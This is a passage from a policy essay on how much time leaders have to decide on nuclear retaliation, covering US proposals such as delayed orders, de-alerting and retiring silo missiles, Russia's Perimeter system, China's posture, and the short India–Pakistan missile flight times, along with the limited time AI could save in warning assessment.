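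A president could issue this guidance without a treaty, a vote in Congress or a new weapon. But it might not change what happens when a warning of attack arrives. Blair reported pressure to decide early in exercises, and the policy of not relying on launch under attack did not end it. Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having the option creates pressure, because a president who lets the deadline pass may later have to answer for it.

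The Pentagon could test whether the guidance worked by comparing how often people playing the president in exercises chose to wait before and after the change. If they still launched early, a stronger measure would be needed.

### Decide under attack

Winnefeld wants the president to be able to order a strike that would start a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had already taken off and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real, he could let the strike go ahead or change it based on what he had learned. If the attack killed him, the forces would still carry out his order.

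The president would still have to give this first order within minutes, but a mistaken order would no longer be final. An enemy also could not prevent retaliation by killing him, which is an advantage over simply waiting, and he would not have to hand his authority to generals. Unlike in the automatic system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, he would decide after the warning and about that particular attack.

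Winnefeld would keep the option of immediate launch for a president who was certain. Falcone and colleagues would replace it, partly because they fear that automation bias or a cyberattack could make a false warning convincing. With a few hours to check, staff could wait for data from other sensors or for proof of an explosion. This delay becomes more useful as a country relies more on AI to interpret its warnings.

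The delay could also help deter a real attack. Falcone and colleagues suggest that an enemy might use a cyberattack to confuse the president about whether missiles were coming, in the hope that he would do nothing. That plan makes less sense if an unsure president can order a delayed strike.

The obvious danger is that a cancellation never reaches the crews. Winnefeld calls the risk extremely remote, since it would require a false warning, an order to launch, and either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the sudden incapacity of a president with no successor at hand. That is reassuring only if these events are unrelated. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a false alarm leads to a delayed order, and one in 1,000 that communications fail for several hours. The chance of both is one in a million if they are independent, but it could be close to one in 1,000 if the same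 cyberattack causes both. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but reply that if no real attack had damaged the network, staff would have hours to find another way to reach the crews.

A less obvious danger is that the president could order a very large response and then die in a real but limited attack. The forces would carry out a strike that he picked in seven minutes, and nobody would be left to reduce it. He could lower this risk by choosing a smaller strike in the first order, though this might weaken the threat of retaliation.

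Winnefeld also answers critics who say that bombers already provide a delayed response, since their crews can turn back. He writes that bombers carry only a small part of the force and that the military rarely puts them on alert. Falcone and colleagues add that a president worried about escalation might prefer to leave the bombers on the ground while he checked the warning, and that he would probably lose them if the attack was real.

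### End launch under attack and de-alert

Blair would remove the option to launch on warning, and Global Zero, the campaign he co-founded, has argued for the same change. The Pentagon would stop planning, training and exercising for it. Staff would use the half hour before impact to move the president, his successors and his advisers to safety. The command network would collect information for a later decision instead of preparing a quick launch.

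Blair wants the network to last as long as the submarines can. In 2020 he estimated that this would raise yearly spending on nuclear command and warning from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more. A president could then take days, weeks or longer to decide, and might answer some attacks with only conventional weapons.

If the United States gave up early launch before improving the network, a president would be relying on links that Blair himself expects to collapse within hours. He replies that launching on warning depends on the same unreliable network and leaves no margin for error. That is a good argument against trusting early launch, but the network's weakness also means that a change of doctrine alone would not guarantee a president days to decide.

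A change in the plans would still leave the missiles able to launch within minutes, whereas de-alerting adds a physical delay. Brown and Lewis list several proposals: technicians could pin open a safety switch in each silo, cover the silos with several metres of soil, remove the missiles' guidance units or store the warheads elsewhere. According to Chambers and colleagues, getting the missiles ready again would take many hours or days under most proposals.

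The measures could cover many weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Global Risk*, estimate that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are ready for use at short notice. On the figures above, roughly 720 to 800 of them are American.

**Deterrence.** Chambers and colleagues think prompt launch discourages a disarming attack in two ways. Russian planners can't be confident of destroying the silo missiles on the ground, and they must fear that a president with only minutes to decide will retaliate massively. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* also makes the first argument, and adds that an attack on the silos could trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

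Blair objects that the second argument treats a rushed and badly chosen response as an advantage. He is right that this is a strange benefit, since the same haste makes a launch on a false warning more likely. The first argument is better, but its strength depends on whether the several hundred warheads on submarines at sea are already enough to deter Russia. The fear of 400 more might stop an attack that those warheads would not, but if they are enough, early launch adds little deterrence and keeps all of its risk.

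**Allies.** Chambers and colleagues warn that allies who doubt American resolve or capabilities might look for other ways to protect themselves. But much of their argument is against giving up all prompt nuclear use, including in a regional war where a president has hours or days. A rule that only barred launching silo missiles before incoming warheads hit would not affect the submarines and bombers that could respond to an attack on an ally. Some allied governments might still see the rule as a sign of weaker commitment, so the United States would have to explain how it differs from giving up prompt use altogether.

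The Obama administration rejected lower alert levels in 2010 because an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready again. Suppose the United States and Russia had both stored their warheads, and the United States could refit 20 missiles a day and Russia 40. After five days, Russia would have 200 ready and the United States 100. Each side would want to start early, and each could mistake the other's preparations for a plan to attack. Ford argues that lowering alert levels could leave leaders with less time, because they would have to take provocative steps earlier in a crisis.

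Supporters reply that nobody has to join the race. Karas notes that Blair and his co-authors in the 1990s thought the remaining American forces would be an adequate deterrent even if Russia stayed on alert. A president who trusted the submarines could leave the silo missiles as they were, though he might not feel able to do that while Russia was refitting its own missiles. Karas also points out that governments might undo the safeguard in a crisis, when it matters most.

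Chambers and colleagues expect launch crews to lose skill if their missiles are not on alert, and to make more mistakes when the missiles are ready again. This seems easier to fix than the other problems because crews already practise in simulators, as Blair did for hundreds of hours. Maintenance teams would also have to practise reversing the changes.

**Verification.** A satellite could see soil piled several metres deep on a silo but not a pinned switch inside it. Karas looked for measures that both countries could verify and afford, that would leave neither side's forces more vulnerable, that both could reverse equally fast, and that would not interfere with arms reduction talks. He found none that convincingly met all these conditions. He adds that how strictly a government should apply them depends on how much importance it gives to nuclear deterrence compared with the risks of high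 alert.

Verification matters less if the aim is only to give the American president more time. The United States could stop planning to launch before impact without checking what Russia had done, because the extra time would come from its own decision. It would need verification if it wanted something in return, or wanted Russian leaders to feel less rushed as well. Chambers and colleagues say Russia has shown little interest in a joint agreement.

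The United States could also change its plans in secret and leave Russia uncertain about them. Chambers and colleagues think there is a significant risk that adversaries would find out. Until Russia found out, the change would not reassure it.

They would reconsider de-alerting if the danger of accidental war had grown or if relations between the nuclear powers had improved. In 2019 they thought neither had happened, and relations have not obviously improved since. But Blair and Falcone and colleagues think the danger of accidental war has grown, because cyberattacks and more complex warning systems have made a mistaken launch more likely.

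### Retire the silo missiles

Removing the silo missiles would remove the deadline they create. No president could restore that deadline in a crisis, and nobody would have to verify whether a missile was on alert. In 1970, Nitze listed moving entirely to submarines as one way to deal with vulnerable silos. Blair would accept either retiring the missiles or taking them off alert.

The main objection to retiring silo missiles is that an attacker would have fewer targets. Chambers and colleagues argue that an attacker now has to hit hundreds of silos spread over several thousand square miles, and that without the silos, a small set of attacks might destroy all the long-range nuclear forces. They also point out that silo missiles are fairly cheap to operate. Winnefeld wants to keep them in case a technical fault disables the other missiles or warheads.

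These are serious reasons to keep the missiles, but not to launch them on warning. An attacker has to aim at 400 silos whether or not the president plans to launch the missiles before they are hit. Missiles held in their silos during an attack could also back up the submarines if those had a technical fault, provided some of the missiles survived. Those who accept the argument about targets could therefore support keeping the silos and still ending launch under attack.

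Retiring the silo-based missiles would also make the United States depend much more on submarines. If Russia learned to track them, the four or five boats on hard alert could become its most important targets. The United States could reduce this danger by keeping more submarines at sea or returning some bombers to alert, but both would cost money. It could not quickly reopen the silos it had closed.

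### Where US force plans are heading

In 2026 the United States is preparing to replace its silo missiles rather than retire them. The new missile, Sentinel, is years late, according to the compilation *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, and the new Columbia-class submarines are 12 months behind schedule. The submarine delay matters more for decision time, because a president who rides out an attack depends mainly on submarines to retaliate. Sentinel's delay leaves more time to reconsider how many silo missiles the country needs, though the compilation mentions no plan to do so.

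The same compilation reports that the Trump administration has signalled that it wants to deploy more warheads and keep the option of putting several on one missile. The Heritage Foundation notes that the silo missiles have room for more warheads. A second warhead on each would raise the number in silos from 400 to 800, or from 23% to 37% of all deployed warheads. Each successful hit on a silo would then destroy two warheads, so a president would lose twice as many by waiting. If the extra 400 warheads went to submarines instead, many would probably survive an attack, and the president would have less reason to hurry.

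## Does the answer change for Russia, China, India and Pakistan?

The answer depends on how far a missile has to fly, how good a country's warning network is, and whether the country plans to launch before the first warheads land. Working early-warning satellites would give a Russian leader far more time than AI could. China seems to be acquiring the ability to launch before impact, which creates a new deadline for its leaders. Missiles between India and Pakistan arrive so fast that AI could save almost no useful time. Much of the evidence about all four countries is inference from satellite images, official statements and the memories of former insiders.

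### Russia: satellites matter more than software

Russia keeps more of its warheads in places an enemy could hit. A table in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) lists 126 long-range missiles in silos and 198 on trucks. Fully loaded, the silo missiles would carry 534 warheads, 400 of them on 40 old SS-18s. An attacker who hit one SS-18 silo could destroy ten warheads, compared with one in an American silo. The trucks can leave their bases, but Karas warned in the late 1990s that missiles still in garrison and submarines still in port were vulnerable, which added to the pressure to launch them early.

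Russia's warning network is also weaker than the American one. In February 2015 Russia had no working early-warning satellites, according to the *Blog archive* of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig. Russia has since launched six new ones. In December 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) estimated that only one still worked, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections.

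Four days later Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) partly withdrew that estimate. Other observers noticed that four of the satellites had begun drifting west at the same time and were still sending radio signals, which suggests a planned move more than a breakdown. Four satellites could watch every likely launch area continuously, but Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* says reliable detection would probably require ten satellites.

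Russia also has a ring of ground radars. A Ukrainian drone attack in May 2024 appears to have damaged both radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. In August 2026 it was still unclear whether the radars were working again, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

A rough calculation suggests that working satellites would save a Russian leader much more time than using AI to speed up the assessment. In Blair's American timetable, satellites detect the attack at minute one, and the president has to decide by minute 17. Suppose a Russian leader had the same timetable but no satellites, and radars detected the missiles only at minute 15. The briefing would then end at minute 24, seven minutes too late. If AI cut two minutes from the assessment, it would still end five minutes too late. Working satellites would bring it forward by 14 minutes, to minute 10. Russian staff may be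 quicker or slower than American staff, and a missile from a nearby American submarine would leave less time in every case.

### Perimeter and the "preliminary command"

Soviet planners seem to have assumed that their leaders would not have enough warning. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) translates notes on how the forces would have retaliated, written by Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet commission for military industry from the 1960s. From the early 1970s, the main plan was to ride out an attack, partly because this gave leaders more time. In the 1980s, engineers hardened some missiles so that they could also launch after the first warheads had exploded but before the rest arrived. Khromov wrote that the order to do this could go out only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He also told Podvig that the Soviet Union never relied on launching before any warheads had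 landed.

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, thinks Russia still uses a multi-stage system for this. When the warning network detects an attack, leaders can issue a "preliminary command", which allows command posts to send a launch order later but doesn't launch anything itself. The command posts then wait for the leaders to order a launch. They can send the launch order themselves only if they have lost contact with the leaders and confirmed the attack, for example by detecting nuclear explosions.

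Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is one of several ways to deliver the launch order. It uses missiles that carry a transmitter instead of a warhead. As they fly across the country, they send the order directly to the silos and, in later versions, to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Silo missiles that survived the attack would launch without any action by their crews. The 2026 table lists three launchers for these command missiles.

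In September 2026, the Sunday Times, the Danish group Danwatch and Russia's Dossier Center published an investigation into a command post inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen, in the Urals. They studied about 2.5 million documents and public records and concluded that Russia had revived Perimeter, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*. Podvig agrees that Russia has greatly expanded the site but says it never switched Perimeter off.

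Victor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, wrote that the system can now operate either automatically or with human operators. Podvig replies that it could do so in the 1980s too. A Soviet document shows that the military did not use the automatic mode then, and even those who wanted to use it proposed switching it on only in a crisis. The public evidence doesn't show which mode Russia uses today.

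### Does assured retaliation take away the pressure?

A Russian leader who trusts this system doesn't have to make an irreversible decision in the few minutes before impact. He can issue the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm is false, nothing will launch because nothing will have exploded. An enemy also can't prevent retaliation by killing him. Winnefeld's delayed order would give an American president some of the same benefits, but he would have to cancel it if the warning turned out to be false, while the Russian order can't take effect without an explosion.

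Podvig concludes that the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than most people think. He argues that Boris Yeltsin could have considered retaliating when the Norwegian rocket appeared, but could not have launched anything on the warning alone.

Some evidence suggests that Russia has also planned to launch before impact. In a 1997 interview quoted by Karas, Igor Sergeyev, who was about to become defence minister, said Russia's land-based missiles could launch within tens of seconds and were the only forces able to strike back while an enemy's missiles were still in flight. Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia as one of the conditions in which it might use nuclear weapons. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (Dvorkin, 2015), the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin urged the American and Russian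 presidents to jointly give up launching on warning and stop practising it, which would make little sense if Russia had no such option.

Podvig accepts that nobody outside Russia really knows whether it has the option now, but he doubts that the basic principles have changed, because geography still leaves Russian leaders too little time. The evidence for the Soviet period is fairly good because it comes from an insider, but it is much weaker for today. Russia may well have both options. If so, Perimeter gives a leader a reason to wait, but he could still choose not to.

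The safeguard would also be weaker in a nuclear war that had started small. If one warhead had exploded in Russia and the fighting had cut communications, both conditions for launching without the leadership could be met, even if the leaders were alive and wanted to stop. Issuing the preliminary command early in a crisis would make this more likely.

For these reasons, Podvig worries less about automation inside the mountain than about automation at the start, when staff assess the warning and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. He doubts it matters whether an operator turns a key when a red light comes on or the signal turns it automatically. People can still catch mistakes before that point. Podvig recounts a case from a book by Valery Yarynich in which missile forces headquarters sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one division raised its readiness, and the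 others recognised the error. Software that carried out the command instantly would remove that check to save time that Russia's system may not need.

Russia has several other ways to gain time. It could complete its satellite network, keep more submarines at sea and move more missile trucks out of their garrisons, though a rival could see sudden moves in a crisis as preparation for an attack. Russia still appears to notify the United States before some missile tests. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* infers this because an American aircraft was there to observe a submarine test in October 2026. The United States could help by keeping its submarines further from Russia. In Barrett and colleagues' model, this reduces the risk of accidental war much more than speeding up processing by a few minutes.

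### China: a deadline of its own making

For decades, China had few missiles, stored most of its warheads separately and planned to retaliate after an attack. Its leaders therefore had no reason to decide within a missile's flight time. They had to worry about whether enough weapons would survive and whether they could still order their use.

China's nuclear posture has begun to change. The Pentagon's yearly report on China's military, published in December 2025, estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has built more than 300 silos in three large fields, and the Pentagon thinks it has put missiles in over 100 of them. The report also describes a Chinese effort to develop "early warning counterstrike", China's version of launch under attack.

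These are American estimates based on intelligence that outsiders can't check, and the Pentagon has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese forces. Commercial satellite images confirm that the silos exist, but they can't show whether a missile carries a warhead or how quickly Chinese leaders intend to launch.

China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, according to the same report. This is close to Blair's figures for the United States, where detection and assessment end at minute four. If China's other steps take about as long as the American ones, AI could give its leaders roughly the same two minutes. But China's network is newer, so its staff have had less time to learn what false alarms look like, and developers have fewer recorded launches to train software on.

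Very little is public about AI in China's nuclear command system. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought the Chinese military was moving towards "intelligent" warfare under an increasingly centralised command, but stressed how little information they had. They divided Chinese views of AI into four groups, ranging from concerned to optimistic. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, calls the way each country is integrating AI into its military "a well-kept secret". The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control doesn't describe how either country is doing so.

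Xi Jinping's own view could matter a great deal. The workshop participants pointed out that he has concentrated power in himself, so he would have to be willing to trust an AI's judgement, and he may be less keen to do so than his generals are. But centralisation could also encourage automation. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that it needed to trust fewer people, though nobody has shown that China is doing this.

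AI may affect China's decision time more by helping adversaries find its missiles than by helping China process warnings. Some participants thought China was expanding its arsenal because it feared its forces might not survive. They expected American AI to get better at finding Chinese missile trucks in sensor data, though China could also use AI to track the searchers and hide from them. China's missile submarines are noisy, so they are easier to find. If Chinese leaders lose confidence in their trucks and submarines, they will have more reason to launch their silo missiles early.

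The silos don't have to create that pressure, though. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of 300 silos would need 600, about a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. It would have to hit the empty silos too if it couldn't tell which ones held missiles. China could use its silos to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived, which would give its leaders hours or days to decide. Quieter submarines, better-protected command links and launch notices would support that choice. China agreed with Russia in 2009 to exchange such notices. Britain and France have no silo missiles, and each relies mainly on a submarine that is always at sea, so neither has to launch within minutes to be able to retaliate.

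### India and Pakistan: flights of five to eight minutes

For short distances, a simple formula gives the approximate flight time of a ballistic missile:

flight time = √(2 × distance / *g*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula assumes the missile takes the path that needs the least energy, but a missile on a flatter path could arrive sooner. The formula also leaves out the engine burn, which adds about a minute.

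| Route | Distance | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Lahore to New Delhi | 430 km | 5 minutes |
| Islamabad to New Delhi | 690 km | 6 minutes |
| Karachi to Mumbai | 880 km | 7 minutes |
| A target deep inside India | 2,000 km | 11 minutes |

In Blair's timetable the briefing ends at minute ten, by which time a missile from Islamabad would have hit New Delhi. If AI saved two minutes, the briefing would end at minute eight, still too late. Even if computers did all the data handling instantly, it would end at minute seven. The leaders would then still have to decide and get their order to the crews.

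The real process might well be slower than this. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have a satellite warning network like the American one, and in both countries staff would have to reach a group of decision-makers rather than one person. If a missile were fired at a target 2,000 kilometres away, AI might leave the target country a minute or two for a decision, but not enough time to launch its own missiles as well.

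Both countries have traditionally avoided this problem by keeping warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. A country that needs hours to assemble its weapons can't launch on a false alarm, and its leaders don't have to decide before an incoming missile lands. India's policy is also to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so its leaders would decide after an explosion, with hours or days to find out what had happened.

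India is probably becoming less strict about storing its warheads apart from their launchers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said in 2025 that India may have begun to keep some warheads on their launchers in peacetime. The evidence is that India is putting newer missiles in sealed canisters, which can hold a missile with its warhead attached, and is sending missile submarines on patrol. A submarine meant to guarantee retaliation has to carry its warheads on patrol, because it can't return to port to collect them in a war. Analysts generally still believe that Pakistan stores its warheads separately, but this is also an inference that the government doesn't publish enough to confirm.

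Submarines with warheads aboard can wait after an attack, so they don't recreate the American problem. Land missiles with warheads attached are more worrying, since crews could launch them quickly on a mistaken warning. Stored warheads also carry a risk, because if Pakistan feared an attack on its storage sites, it might assemble its weapons and move them out early in a crisis. India could then have only a few hours to work out whether Pakistan was preparing to use them.

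AI could help with that longer problem by sorting intelligence or assessing the damage after a strike. It could also make the problem worse by helping an attacker find the weapons. Suppose AI let India confirm the position of a Pakistani missile truck in two minutes, and India's missile took seven minutes to arrive. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere in an area of about 110 square kilometres. With a 30-minute flight, the area would be about 1,400 square kilometres. Short flights therefore make AI much more useful to an attacker, while leaving little time for it to save the defender.

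An accident in March 2022 shows why the ability to wait matters. India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile that crashed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back, and India did not publicly explain the accident until two days later. In the fighting of May 2025, both countries used conventional missiles and drones against each other's military bases. If that happened again, a faster classifier wouldn't help warning staff determine whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead.

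India and Pakistan already have a military hotline, which their commanders used to arrange the 2025 ceasefire, and a 2005 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles like the one India fired by accident, so extending it to them would be a simple improvement. Neither measure can reliably establish within six minutes whether an alarm is real. Leaders on both sides will have time to decide only if they are confident that enough of their weapons, and the communication links to them, would survive the first explosion.
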